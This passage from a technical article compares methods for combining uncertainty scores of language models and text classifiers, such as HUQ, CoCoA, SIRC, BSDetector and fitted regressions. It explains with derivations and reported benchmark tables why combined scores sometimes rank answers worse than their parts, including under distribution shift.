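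The medical study tested both rules on text classifiers, each trained for one task, rather than on models that generate answers. The tasks in the next table are predicting deaths in hospital, choosing one of 363 diagnoses for an outpatient visit, and assigning several of 50 diagnosis codes to a hospital stay. The measure is scaled like PRR and covers the first half of the rejection curve. It uses errors for the first two tasks and F1, which combines precision and recall, for the third.

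| Score | Deaths | Outpatient diagnosis | Diagnosis codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| HUQ | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| HUQ-2 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

On two tasks where the two scores were about equally good, both rules clearly improved on them. On outpatient visits, where the distance was worse than random, the rules did no harm. Replacing this distance with a more robust one, which scored only 0.17 alone, raised HUQ to 0.47, the best result on that task. Rejecting the 40% of cases that this version of HUQ rated most uncertain raised accuracy by 15%. The outpatient test is the most realistic because its data come from about 9 million records of real visits in one European city.

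The main competitor was Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier 20 times with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. Its best version scored 0.49 on deaths, slightly ahead of HUQ-2, and 0.44 on outpatient visits. On diagnosis codes it was worse than random rejection. HUQ and HUQ-2 need only one run of the classifier.

It is less clear whether HUQ-2 improves on HUQ. The study tested both rules with three distance-based scores on eight datasets, and HUQ-2 scored higher in 13 of the 24 comparisons, lower in nine and the same in two. Five of the datasets concern depression and anxiety and have between 190 and 557 texts each. On these five, results often differed more between repeated training runs than between the two rules, and on some of them both rules ranked cases worse than one of the scores they combine.

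### Multiplying probability by disagreement

Multiplication avoids most of the scale problem. Changing the units of one score multiplies every product by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. *CoCoA*, short for Confidence and Consistency-based Approaches, multiplies a score computed from the probability of one answer by the disagreement between that answer and several sampled answers.

Vashurin and colleagues derive this product from expected loss. They treat the answer $y$ as a guess at another answer $y'$ drawn from the same model, and define a loss for every mismatch:

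- If the loss is 1 whenever $y'$ differs from $y$ in any way, the expected loss is $1 - p(y \mid x)$, which is 1 minus the sequence probability.
- If the loss is $1 - s(y, y')$, where $s$ is the similarity in meaning from 0 to 1, the expected loss is the average disagreement.
- If the loss is $u(y \mid x)\,(1 - s(y, y'))$, where $u$ is an uncertainty score from the probabilities, $u$ doesn't depend on $y'$ and comes out of the average.

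With $M$ samples, the last case gives

$$\text{CoCoA} = u(y \mid x) \times \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1 - s(y, y_i)\bigr).$$

The derivation shows that sequence probability and disagreement are expected losses of the same general form. It supports the product less strongly, because the product follows only if the chosen loss already contains $u$ as a factor. The average also uses the model's own answers instead of the correct answer, so a mistake that the model repeats in every sample has an expected loss of zero.

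The product can correct a ranking by sequence probability, as it does for the two patients in the earlier example of paraphrases. Sequence probability ranks "asthma" (0.60) as safer than "heart attack" (0.50). But four of the ten samples for the "asthma" patient have a different meaning, compared with one of ten for the "heart attack" patient. With $u = -\ln p$, "heart attack" scores $0.69 \times 0.1 = 0.07$ and "asthma" scores $0.51 \times 0.4 = 0.20$, so the product ranks "heart attack" as safer.

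Vashurin and colleagues tested the idea on base models. The table shows the average PRR for Llama 3.1 8B over the first half of the rejection curve.

| Task | Sequence probability | Disagreement | Product | Product, predicted disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.409 | 0.437 | 0.451 | 0.449 |
| Translation | 0.399 | 0.421 | 0.519 | 0.502 |
| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.024 | 0.378 | 0.358 |

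The product of the sequence probability and disagreement scores outperformed each score alone in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks. It also outperformed both of its parts when perplexity or mean token entropy replaced sequence probability. On Llama's summaries, multiplying by disagreement helped even though disagreement alone was almost no better than chance. These results are averages over datasets, so the product may still have done worse than one of its parts on individual datasets.

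The last column shows CoCoA Light, a version that needs less computation because a small network, once trained, replaces the extra samples. The network learns to predict disagreement from a middle-layer hidden state, much as an entropy probe predicts semantic entropy, and needs no marked answers. Across the nine combinations, CoCoA Light's average PRR was 0.43, compared with 0.44 for the full version and 0.37 for sequence probability.

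Adding the two scores instead of multiplying them gave worse results. Vashurin and colleagues think that a sum underemphasizes the interaction between probability and disagreement, but the scores' different scales may be part of the reason. Their sum is unweighted, and disagreement cannot exceed 1, while $-\ln p$ is 10.5 for an answer of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each. Disagreement would therefore have had little influence on the order of long answers, much as the probabilities had none in the five-answer example. Standardising the scores or converting them to ranks before adding them would have made the comparison fairer.

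Unlike a sum, a product also fails to reflect how improbable the answer was when every sample agrees completely with it, because the disagreement is then zero and so is the product. The similarity model that Vashurin and colleagues use gives graded values, so an exact zero should be rare, but a very small disagreement has nearly the same effect.

CoCoA was never the best score in the study by Chauhan and colleagues, which used hosted models. Those models had gone through post-training, which can make output probabilities less trustworthy, and the study compared CoCoA with many more alternatives. The strong results on base models may therefore not carry over to the models most people use.

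### An earlier rule for softmax confidence

SIRC also multiplies two factors, but lets the second one matter only when it is unusual. Xia and Bouganis (2022) proposed it for image classifiers in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. Let $p$ be the maximum softmax probability and $s$ a second score, computed inside the network, that falls when an image is unlike the training images. As an uncertainty score, the rule is

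$$(1-p)\left(1 + e^{-b(s-a)}\right).$$

The constants are $a = \mu - 3\sigma$ and $b = 1/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $s$ on ordinary images. Setting them does not require marking any answers.

For an image with an average value of $s$, the second factor is 1.05, so the ranking is almost the same as under softmax confidence alone. If $s$ is five standard deviations below average, the factor is 8.4. An unfamiliar image with $p = 0.95$ then gets 0.42 and ranks as riskier than an ordinary one with $p = 0.70$, which gets 0.31. An equally unfamiliar image with $p = 0.99$ gets only 0.08, so very high confidence still produces a low risk score. Unlike HUQ, the rule has no threshold at which the score jumps.

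### Averaging agreement and self-assessment

When a provider hides the token probabilities, the available scores come from text alone. BSDetector, which Chen and Mueller introduced in 2024, combines the agreement among sampled answers with the model's assessment of its own answer:

$$\text{confidence} = \beta \times \text{agreement} + (1-\beta) \times \text{self-assessment}.$$

Both parts lie between 0 and 1, so they can be added directly. But the part that varies more across answers has more influence on the ranking. Suppose a model rates nearly all its answers between 0.90 and 1, while agreement ranges from 0.2 to 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, an answer with an agreement of 0.6 and a self-assessment of 0.99 gets 0.795, while one with 0.7 and 0.91 gets 0.805. A small difference in agreement outweighs a difference in self-assessment that spans almost its whole range, even though the formula weights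 both parts equally. Vashurin and colleagues object that BSDetector depends on the model's ability to judge itself and requires someone to choose $\beta$.

Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only text, using four models and four dataset settings. No method was consistently best. Hybrid methods, among which they include BSDetector, did well under most conditions, as did methods that have the model compare several candidate answers. On questions with a fixed list of options, methods that use the list had a clearer advantage, but BSDetector is meant for open-ended questions. The finding supports combining different signals, but it is weak evidence for a weighted average in particular because the hybrids differ considerably in design.

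### Letting a third signal choose

HUQ uses distance both as a score and to select which formula applies. A system could instead select the formula with a separate signal, and the ambiguity of the question is a natural choice. For example, semantic entropy is a poor indicator of error when a question has several correct answers, so a system could use it only for questions with one correct answer and use a correctness probe for the others.

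The system then has to merge two lists ranked by different scores. If it compares answers by their rank within each list, it can let more wrong answers through than necessary. Suppose 500 questions have one correct answer and the model gets 40% of them wrong, while another 500 have several correct answers and it gets 10% wrong. An operator wants to withhold 200 answers. If the system ranks within each group, it withholds 100 from each. Even with a perfect order in both groups, it lets through 100 wrong answers to the first kind of question and withholds 50 right answers to the second. A perfect order over the merged list would let only 50 wrong answers through.

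To merge the lists properly, the system needs an estimated error rate for each score within its group, so it needs marked answers from both groups. The signal is also sometimes wrong. If it labels an ambiguous question as clear, the system applies the score least suited to that question.

### What a fixed rule saves and what it costs

Formulas and switching rules mainly reduce the number of marked answers needed. CoCoA and SIRC need none to set their formulas, BSDetector has one weight to choose, HUQ-2 has two settings and HUQ has three. The operator still needs marked answers to choose a threshold for withholding, and a rule that includes SATRMD needs them to train that estimator. A rule with so few settings is less likely to fit chance patterns, which may be why HUQ never performed much worse than sequence probability.

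The drawback of a formula without settings is that it gives each score the same role on every dataset, whether or not the score is useful there. A regression fitted to marked answers can give one score almost no weight, or make use of two scores that are much more useful together than either is alone, as with Llama on MMLU. HUQ and CoCoA also don't produce probabilities of error. A HUQ score of 850 is a rank, and a CoCoA score of 0.20 has no direct meaning. An operator who wants to apply Chow's rule with a stated penalty has to convert these scores to probabilities first, for instance by fitting a logistic regression with the combined score as its only input, which requires fitting only two numbers.

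## Why a combined score can rank worse than one of its parts

A combiner with the best possible weights would never rank answers worse than its best input does, because it could give the other inputs a weight of zero. But real combiners learn their weights from a limited number of marked answers or use a formula fixed in advance. Both kinds often rank answers worse than one of their inputs does, even when the test questions come from the same source as the training questions.

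### The best possible gain from two scores

Suppose an uncertainty score follows one normal distribution (a bell curve) among right answers and another among wrong ones. Scale it so that its standard deviation is 1 within each group. Its separation $d$ is the average score of the wrong answers minus the average score of the right ones. A randomly chosen wrong answer then scores higher than a randomly chosen right one by $d$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so

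$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

Now take two such scores with separations $d_1$ and $d_2$. Let $c$ be their correlation among answers of the same kind, right or wrong. If a combiner adds them with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the separation of the sum, in units of its own standard deviation, is

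$$\frac{w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2c\,w_1 w_2}}.$$

This is largest when $w_1$ is proportional to $d_1 - c\,d_2$ and $w_2$ to $d_2 - c\,d_1$. Substituting these weights gives the best possible separation:

$$d^2 = \frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2c\,d_1 d_2}{1 - c^2}.$$

*Combining Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy in Detecting Diseases With Group‐Tested Data* states the general result for any number of medical markers and credits it to Su and Liu. *Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models* (2026) uses this result to plot the best AUROC when the correlation differs between the two groups. With the scaling used here, the formula still holds when the two correlations differ, if $c$ is their average.

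The formula also reproduces the figures that *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* gives for hypothetical patients and two predictors with separations of 0.5 and 1. The better predictor alone has an AUROC of 0.760. The best combination of the two reaches 0.770 when their correlation is 0.2, 0.777 when it is 0.1, and 0.795 when it is −0.1.

When $c = d_2/d_1$, the second score gets zero weight and adds nothing. A weak score therefore helps only if it is nearly independent of the strong one. If its separation is a fifth of the strong score's, a correlation of only 0.2 removes the whole gain.

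The next table applies the formula to two scores with AUROCs of 0.884 and 0.813, which correspond to separations of 1.69 and 1.26.

| Correlation $c$ | AUROC, best weights | AUROC, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| 0.3 | 0.906 | 0.902 |
| 0.5 | 0.893 | 0.886 |
| 0.74 | 0.884 | 0.868 |
| 0.9 | 0.898 | 0.858 |

In the last row, the best weight on the weaker score is negative. The two scores share so much of their random variation that subtracting some of the weaker score from the stronger one cancels part of it, which a rule that can only add scores cannot do.

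Standardising two scores and adding them gives them equal weight. Equal weighting loses little AUROC here when the correlation is low, but the result depends on how good the second score is. At $c = 0.3$, adding a second score with equal weight to one with an AUROC of 0.884 lowers the AUROC if the second score's own AUROC is below about 0.77.

### A probe with too much weight

The AUROCs of 0.884 and 0.813 are for semantic entropy and the correctness probe, as measured by Phillips and colleagues for Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA. The rank correlation between the two scores over all the answers was 0.51, partly because both scores tend to be higher for wrong answers. With 36% of the answers wrong, a correlation of 0.3 among the right answers and among the wrong ones would produce an overall correlation of about 0.52, so 0.3 is a reasonable value for $c$. The best weights should then give an AUROC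 of about 0.906, but the logistic combiner reached only 0.863.

The figure of 0.906 is only a rough benchmark, because semantic entropy is exactly zero for many answers and so does not follow a bell curve. But a combiner could have reached 0.884 by ignoring the probe. The table gives the AUROCs for all 12 pairs of model and dataset.

| Model | Dataset | Semantic entropy | Probe | Combined | Change from the better part |
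|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 | −0.021 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | BioASQ | 0.737 | 0.669 | 0.702 | −0.035 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MedicalQA | 0.688 | 0.642 | 0.666 | −0.022 |
| Qwen3 4B | TriviaQA | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 | +0.022 |
| Qwen3 4B | BioASQ | 0.717 | 0.709 | 0.722 | +0.005 |
| Qwen3 4B | MedicalQA | 0.648 | 0.671 | 0.681 | +0.010 |
| Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 | +0.033 |
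| Gemma 3 4B | BioASQ | 0.777 | 0.746 | 0.761 | −0.016 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MedicalQA | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.789 | +0.034 |
| Ministral 8B | TriviaQA | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 | −0.027 |
| Ministral 8B | BioASQ | 0.811 | 0.759 | 0.791 | −0.020 |
| Ministral 8B | MedicalQA | 0.772 | 0.569 | 0.628 | −0.144 |

The combination ranks answers worse than semantic entropy alone in seven of the 12 pairs. All seven are among the eight pairs where semantic entropy is better than the probe. In the other four, where the probe is better or equal, the combination ranks answers better than semantic entropy does. One would expect this pattern from a combiner that gives the probe too much weight.

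The same thing happened when average log-probability replaced semantic entropy. Average log-probability was better than the probe in only two pairs, and in both the combination did worse than average log-probability and almost exactly as well as the probe alone. For Ministral on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.783 for average log-probability, 0.750 for the probe and 0.753 for the combination.

A likely cause, as Phillips and colleagues acknowledge, is that they fitted the combiner on the same answers they had used to train the probe, and the probe's predictions are unusually accurate on those answers. They call the resulting bias mild.

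Under the normal model, the bias could be large enough to explain the loss for Llama on TriviaQA. With both scores scaled as before, the best combination gives the probe 0.57 times the weight of semantic entropy. A combination does worse than semantic entropy alone once the probe's weight is about twice that of semantic entropy. If the probe's AUROC were 0.99 on its own training answers, the weights that look best on those answers would give the probe four times the weight of semantic entropy. On new answers, this combination would have an AUROC of 0.860, close to the reported 0.863. The 0.99 is an assumption, since the paper does not report how well the probe did on its training answers.

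The same explanation fits Ministral on MedicalQA. Even equal weights should give an AUROC of about 0.72 if $c$ is 0.3, so the observed 0.628 suggests that the combined score depended mostly on the probe. Replacing logistic regression with a small neural network trained on the same two scores lowered the AUROC further, to 0.581.

Fitting the combiner on out-of-fold predictions fixes this, because each probe then scores only answers whose marks were not used to train it. With the 700 answers divided into five parts, this takes five extra logistic regressions and no extra marking. The final probe is trained on all 700 answers, more than the other five, so the combiner may give it slightly too little weight, but this error should be much smaller than the original one. Vazhentsev and colleagues use a separate half of the answers for each stage, which serves the same purpose but leaves less training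 data for each stage.

This explanation is a well-supported inference, but nobody has repeated the 12 comparisons with out-of-fold predictions to test it. Differences in scale between the scores may also have affected the weights. A penalty on large weights most affects a score that varies over a narrow range, because that score needs a large weight to have any influence. Phillips and colleagues describe standardising the inputs to their probes but not the inputs to the combiner.

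Chance may explain some of the losses too. With about 150 test questions per pair, each of the six smaller losses is no larger than the standard error of a single AUROC. All four models also answered questions from the same pool, so the seven losses are not independent evidence. The loss for Ministral on MedicalQA is less likely to be due to chance, because it is more than twice its standard error even if the errors in the two AUROCs are unrelated. Those errors are probably positively correlated, which would make the standard error of the loss smaller.

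Whether a combination does worse than one of its parts can also depend on the measure. For Ministral on BioASQ, adding the probe lowered AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791 but improved E-AURC (lower is better) from 0.132 to 0.114. The combination made more ranking mistakes overall but fewer among the most confident answers. By E-AURC, the combination of semantic entropy and the probe did worse than one of its parts in six pairs, in one of them by only 0.001.

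### A misleading partner

In experiments by Vazhentsev and colleagues, sequence probability sometimes ranked answers worse than chance. For Llama 3.1 8B on XSum, a set of news articles to summarise, it had a PRR of −0.343 when summaries were graded with ROUGE-L, so rejecting the summaries it scored as most uncertain lowered the average quality of the rest. SATMD, the distance-based estimator without the background correction, had a PRR of 0.189 on the same summaries. Combining the two with HUQ, the switching rule, gave a PRR of −0.326.

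HUQ ranks familiar answers by sequence probability alone and gives distance weight only for unfamiliar ones. If nearly every answer falls on the familiar side of the tuned threshold, the ranking is almost the same as sequence probability's, and the result looks consistent with this. Other HUQ settings would have ranked the summaries by distance alone and kept the 0.189, and it is unclear why tuning on marked answers did not select them. With SATRMD, which includes the background correction, HUQ avoided the problem and reached 0.395.

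A fitted regression can reverse a misleading score. For example, it can learn to treat a more probable answer as riskier, whereas HUQ always treats it as safer. The PRRs below are for Gemma 2 9B, with answers graded by ROUGE-L.

| Dataset | Sequence probability | SATMD | HUQ | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | −0.526 | −0.018 | −0.527 | 0.581 |
| MedQUAD | −0.389 | −0.357 | −0.388 | 0.672 |

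On both datasets, the regression combined two bad scores into a good one. The paper does not list the fitted weights, but a reversed sign is the simplest explanation. Answer length probably makes sequence probability misleading on these datasets. A very short answer has a high sequence probability but reproduces little of a long reference, so its ROUGE-L score is low. Perplexity, which removes the effect of length, had PRRs of 0.557 and 0.757 on the same answers. On XSum, perplexity was as misleading as sequence probability, so length cannot be the reason there.

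Each combination of an estimator with sequence probability has 32 results, 16 for each model. These counts compare each result with that of the estimator or sequence probability alone, whichever is better.

| Combination | Better than both parts | Tied with the better part | Worse than the better part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with SATMD | 20 | 1 | 11 |
| Regression with SATRMD | 17 | 0 | 15 |
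| HUQ with SATRMD | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| HUQ with SATMD | 6 | 2 | 24 |

This is a strict test, because an operator would not know in advance which part is better. Many of the losses are also small. Of the regression's 15 losses with SATRMD, seven are below 0.02 and the largest is 0.082. The largest losses with SATMD are much larger, at 0.515 for HUQ and 0.464 for the regression.

### Results worse than both parts

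Two results for the regression with SATMD are difficult to explain by a badly chosen balance between the parts.

| Model and dataset | Sequence probability | SATMD | Regression with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SciQ | 0.582 | 0.385 | 0.178 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MMLU | 0.784 | 0.657 | 0.320 |

In the normal model, a sum of two scores with positive weights always has at least as large a separation as its weaker part. A combination with a smaller separation than both parts must have a negative weight or scores that are far from normal. In-sample predictions are not the cause, because the regression was fitted on a separate half of the training answers. Overfitting is also unlikely, because that half has 2,500 answers on these datasets and the regression has only 11 weights and a constant.

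A combined score may rank worse than one of its parts because linear regression minimises the average squared difference between its predictions and the grades, while a selective system only needs the answers in the right order. The two goals lead to the same weights when the scores are normally distributed with equal spreads in both groups, but a few extreme values can make the weights differ. The following example has eight answers, each with a distance score and a second score that is either 0 or 1.

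| Answer | Distance | Second score | Mark | Regression's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | right | 0.21 |
| B | 1 | 0 | right | 0.23 |
| C | 2 | 0 | right | 0.26 |
| D | 3 | 1 | right | 0.58 |
| E | 4 | 0 | wrong | 0.30 |
| F | 5 | 1 | wrong | 0.63 |
| G | 6 | 1 | wrong | 0.65 |
| H | 30 | 1 | wrong | 1.14 |

The regression is fitted to predict 0 for right answers and 1 for wrong ones. Distance alone puts all eight answers in the correct order, for an AUROC of 1, while the second score has an AUROC of 0.75. The regression has an AUROC of 0.94, because it ranks D, which is right, as riskier than E, which is wrong. If distance had a large weight, the prediction for H would be far above 1, and its squared error would outweigh the errors on the other answers. The regression therefore gives distance a small weight and uses the second score to separate the other answers. If H had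 a distance of 7, the regression would order all eight correctly.

Mahalanobis distances have no upper limit, so extreme values are plausible in the real data. SATRMD subtracts each token's distance to the background, which should reduce many of these extremes. The regression with SATRMD scored 0.542 on SciQ and 0.769 on MMLU for the same two models. These scores are consistent with extreme values in the data, but no experiment has isolated the effect of squared error.

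Another possible cause is the last step of the method, which recomputes the means and covariances from all the training answers but keeps the regression weights. If the new distances are systematically larger or smaller than the old ones, the balance between distance and probability in the combined score changes, but a score based on distance alone still ranks the answers in the same order. The effect could be large on MMLU, where an answer may be a single letter. Half of the training answers would then supply at most 2,500 tokens, which is too few for a stable covariance matrix because each of Gemma's hidden states has 3,584 numbers. However, recomputing the distances cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama has the same problem on MMLU and its regression with SATMD still reached 0.836 there, well above both parts.

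Choosing weights to optimise the ranking itself can avoid the mismatch between squared error and order. *Entropy Methods on Finding Optimal Linear Combinations with an Application to Biomarkers* describes medical research that does this by maximising estimates of AUROC directly. Chauhan and colleagues also tested a weighted average that maximises AUROC on the training answers. It did about as well as logistic regression, which does not maximise AUROC. All the scores in that study lie between 0 and 1, so the choice of objective may matter little when no score has extreme values.

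### Redundant scores

Combining two scores that measure nearly the same thing helps little. If both have the same separation and their correlation is $c$, the best combination multiplies that separation by $\sqrt{2/(1+c)}$. For two scores with an AUROC of 0.75, the combined AUROC is 0.80 when $c$ is 0.3 but only 0.756 when $c$ is 0.9. A small error in the weights can cancel a gain that small. *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points* similarly reports that, in simulations of medical markers, the gain shrank as the correlation rose, and little of it remained at correlations of 0.7 or more.

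This probably explains why Chauhan and colleagues gained so little from combining six scores based on one answer's token probabilities. The best combiner failed to beat the best single score of this type in nine of 20 settings, with three ties and six losses. The losses were at most 0.007 in AUROC, so the redundant scores did little harm. The largest gain was 0.047, for Gemini-2.5-Flash on a set of mathematics problems called OpenR1-Math. Chauhan and colleagues also suspect that the six scores lack diversity, but they do not report the correlations that would confirm it.

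### Surplus scores

Every additional score needs a weight, and a limited number of answers marked right or wrong can determine each weight only roughly. A useless score should have a weight of zero, but chance differences between right and wrong answers in the training set will give it a nonzero weight, which adds only noise to the combined score on new answers.

The normal model shows how much this can cost. Suppose one good score has a separation $d$, and $k$ other scores are useless and independent of it and of each other. If the training set has $n_r$ right and $n_w$ wrong answers, the fitted weight of each useless score varies around zero with a variance of about $1/n_r + 1/n_w$. On new answers, the separation falls from $d$ to roughly

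$$\frac{d^2}{\sqrt{d^2 + k\left(\frac{1}{n_r} + \frac{1}{n_w}\right)}}.$$

Suppose a good score with an AUROC of 0.82 is combined with 18 useless ones, using weights fitted to 700 marked answers. If half the answers are wrong, the AUROC falls to 0.813. If only 49 are wrong, as with a model that is 93% accurate, it falls to about 0.795. The drop depends more on the number of wrong answers than on the total number of answers. A penalty on large weights reduces the drop by pulling the weights on the useless scores towards zero.

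Gemini-2.5-Flash answers 93% of HotpotQA questions correctly, and its results on that dataset seem to be an example, though the figures may not be comparable. Combining only the scores that need no token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.857, while combining the full set, which includes those scores, gave 0.822. The best single score had an AUROC of 0.828 in the restricted set and 0.818 in the full set. Because the full set contains every score in the restricted one, its best score could not be lower if the data and runs were the same. Differences in the data or runs may therefore account for part of the gap between the two combined scores.

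This is also the only one of the 20 short-answer settings in which the full set did worse than the restricted one. In the other 19, the additional scores helped, by up to 0.117. Surplus scores were a minor risk in that study, which had 700 marked answers and used combiners that limit their own complexity. An operator with 100 marked answers, most of them right, has more reason to leave out scores that seem unlikely to help. In the simulations of medical markers, the best weights also varied widely when samples were small.

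### Overfitted trees and incomplete searches

In tests by Chauhan and colleagues, gradient boosting did worse than the best single score in seven settings. The four settings where it fell furthest behind all came from datasets where the language model was nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

| Model and dataset | Model's accuracy | Best single score | Gradient boosting | Logistic regression |
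|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, BigMath | 94% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 93% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, HotpotQA | 93% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SimpleQA | 8% | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

In each case, the training set contained only about 40 to 60 answers of the rarer kind. With so few examples, boosted trees can form groups that reflect chance more than any real difference. Having few mistakes to train on seems to make gradient boosting unreliable, but it doesn't always fail. It did well for Gemini-2.5-Pro on BigMath and HotpotQA, where the model was right 93% and 94% of the time.

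The other three losses, each about 0.01, are on single claims about edible mushrooms. On claims about rivers, gradient boosting became slightly worse as the training data grew. Its AUROC for GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.674 when trained on a fifth of the dataset to 0.663 when trained on seven-tenths. Chauhan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but that explanation is incomplete because more data normally reduces overfitting. Claims from the same answer may tend to be right or wrong together. If so, using some of them to train the trees and others to choose the trees' complexity would make overly complex trees look better than they are. Chauhan and colleagues do not say whether they kept the claims from each answer together when choosing the complexity.

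A simple combiner can also rank worse than one of its parts because the search for weights missed the best ones. For Gemini-2.5-Flash on OpenR1-Math, P(True), the model's probability that its own answer is true, had an AUROC of 0.86. The weighted average of 19 scores had only 0.80, although giving P(True) a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0 would have achieved 0.86. The search program tried 1,000 sets of weights, which is few for 19 scores, and it probably never came close to that one. A random forest reached 0.90 with the same scores, so combining them could help. Starting the search by trying each score alone would add only 19 trials and guarantee that the chosen weights do at least as well as the best single score on the training answers.

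## What happens when the questions change

A clinic might train an estimator on answers to questions about prescriptions, then open the system to questions about test results. This difference between the training questions and the ones users ask is called a distribution shift. It can make the estimator less accurate. It can also make the combiner's weights wrong, because the combiner still gives the estimator the weight that suited the old questions.

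### How outdated weights add to the damage

The normal model from the previous section can separate these two effects. Suppose sequence probability has a separation of 1, a trained estimator has a separation of 1.5, and the two scores are uncorrelated among right answers and among wrong ones. The best weights are then 1 and 1.5. On the new questions, sequence probability keeps its separation of 1, but the estimator's falls to 0.2.

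| AUROC | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability alone | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| Estimator alone | 0.856 | 0.556 |
| Combination, weights from the old questions | 0.899 | 0.695 |
| Combination, best weights for each set | 0.899 | 0.765 |

Even with ideal weights, the combination would fall from 0.899 to 0.765 because the estimator is no longer very informative. The outdated weights lower it further to 0.695, which is worse than sequence probability alone.

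A shift can also change how widely the estimator's values vary. If they spread out twice as much on the new questions, the estimator has twice the influence on the sum, even though its weight is the same. The combination's AUROC then falls to 0.640. The spread could easily widen like this for an estimator based on distances, since unfamiliar answers may lie far outside the range of the training answers.

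### Training on every dataset except one

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested their estimators under a large shift, using Llama 3.1 8B. They trained on 400 answers from each of ten datasets and tested on an eleventh. The next table gives the PRR for sequence probability and for two ways of combining it with SATRMD, their distance-based estimator: the switching rule HUQ and the linear regression. The last column gives the regression's PRR when it was trained on answers from the test dataset's own training set.

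| Test dataset and quality measure | Sequence probability | HUQ | Regression | Regression, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum, ROUGE-L | 0.452 | 0.413 | 0.207 | 0.383 |
| SamSum, AlignScore | 0.218 | 0.229 | 0.314 | 0.408 |
| MedQUAD, ROUGE-L | 0.297 | 0.293 | 0.304 | 0.466 |
| MedQUAD, AlignScore | 0.356 | 0.355 | 0.304 | 0.575 |
| TruthfulQA, AlignScore | 0.277 | 0.283 | 0.122 | 0.353 |
| SciQ, AlignScore | 0.582 | 0.644 | 0.598 | 0.542 |
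| MMLU, accuracy | 0.405 | 0.770 | 0.681 | 0.816 |

HUQ had the best mean rank of the eight methods tested, 1.71, followed by sequence probability with 2.29. The regression had 3.00. Over these seven results, the regression's average PRR fell from 0.51 without the shift to 0.36 with it, slightly below the 0.37 of sequence probability, which needs no training. HUQ's average fell only from 0.46 to 0.43.

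The performance of SAPLMA, the small neural network that reads one layer's hidden state, declined even more under the shift. Its average PRR dropped from 0.35 to 0.08, and on MMLU it did worse than random rejection. The published table has no result for SATRMD alone, so we can't tell from it how much of the regression's decline comes from the estimator and how much from the weights.

The regression trails sequence probability most on SamSum, a set of chat summaries, when ROUGE-L grades the summaries, but it leads when AlignScore grades them. All the training grades in this test came from AlignScore, so part of the ROUGE-L loss may come from the change in grading method. That change can't explain the result on TruthfulQA, where the regression trails by 0.155 even though AlignScore graded both the training and test answers.

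Mixing ten datasets may have contributed to the problem. Suppose half the training answers come from a dataset on which the model is right 90% of the time and half from one on which it is right 40% of the time. An estimator that only recognises the dataset has an AUROC of 0.77 on the mixture but 0.5 within either dataset. A regression can reduce its training error by learning differences in accuracy between datasets, which don't help it rank answers to a single new set of questions.

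### Why HUQ may hold up better

HUQ converts both scores to ranks among stored reference answers, which limits the influence of extreme values. Suppose SATRMD gives every reference answer a value below 30 and gives two new answers 45 and 35. The new answers have probability ranks of 300 and 600 out of 1,000. Both get the maximum distance rank of 1,000, so with equal weights HUQ gives them combined scores of 650 and 800, which keeps their order by sequence probability. A regression would still use the difference between 45 and 35, and would reverse the order if it weighted that difference heavily enough.

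HUQ ranks the new answers by probability alone if they all fall below its threshold for familiar answers, or if they all lie beyond the reference range and tuning has given probability some weight. In either case, a useless distance score can't do much harm.

The results partly support this explanation. In four of the seven rows, HUQ's result is within about 0.01 of sequence probability's, as it would be if distance had little effect on the order. But ranks can't help when a misleading estimator gives values inside the reference range. Vazhentsev and colleagues also did not test why HUQ did better.

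HUQ's lead also depends heavily on MMLU. Without that dataset, its average PRR is 0.37, compared with 0.36 for sequence probability and 0.31 for the regression. Oddly, HUQ scored 0.770 on MMLU after training on other datasets but only 0.609 after training on MMLU itself. MMLU's single-letter answers supply few tokens for estimating a covariance matrix, and the other datasets supply many more, which might explain the improvement. However, the regression used the same kind of training answers and got worse. The safest conclusion is that HUQ rarely did much worse than sequence probability under this shift and did far better on one dataset.

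### Moving between similar datasets

Chauhan and colleagues tested a milder shift by training a combiner on one dataset and using it on another of the same type. They paired two sets of mathematics problems, two sets of factual questions, and the claims about rivers and mushrooms. For code, they trained on problems that ask for a program that reads input and prints output, and tested on problems that ask for a function. With four models, this made 28 settings.

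The transferred combiner had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 23 settings, tied in two and did worse in three. Compared with a combiner trained on the target dataset, it lost nothing in 13 settings and at most 0.03 in the others. The three defeats by a single score were also small:

| Model and test dataset | Best single score | Transferred combiner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, BigMath | 0.86 | 0.85 |
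| GPT-4o-mini, SimpleQA | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, code | 0.81 | 0.79 |

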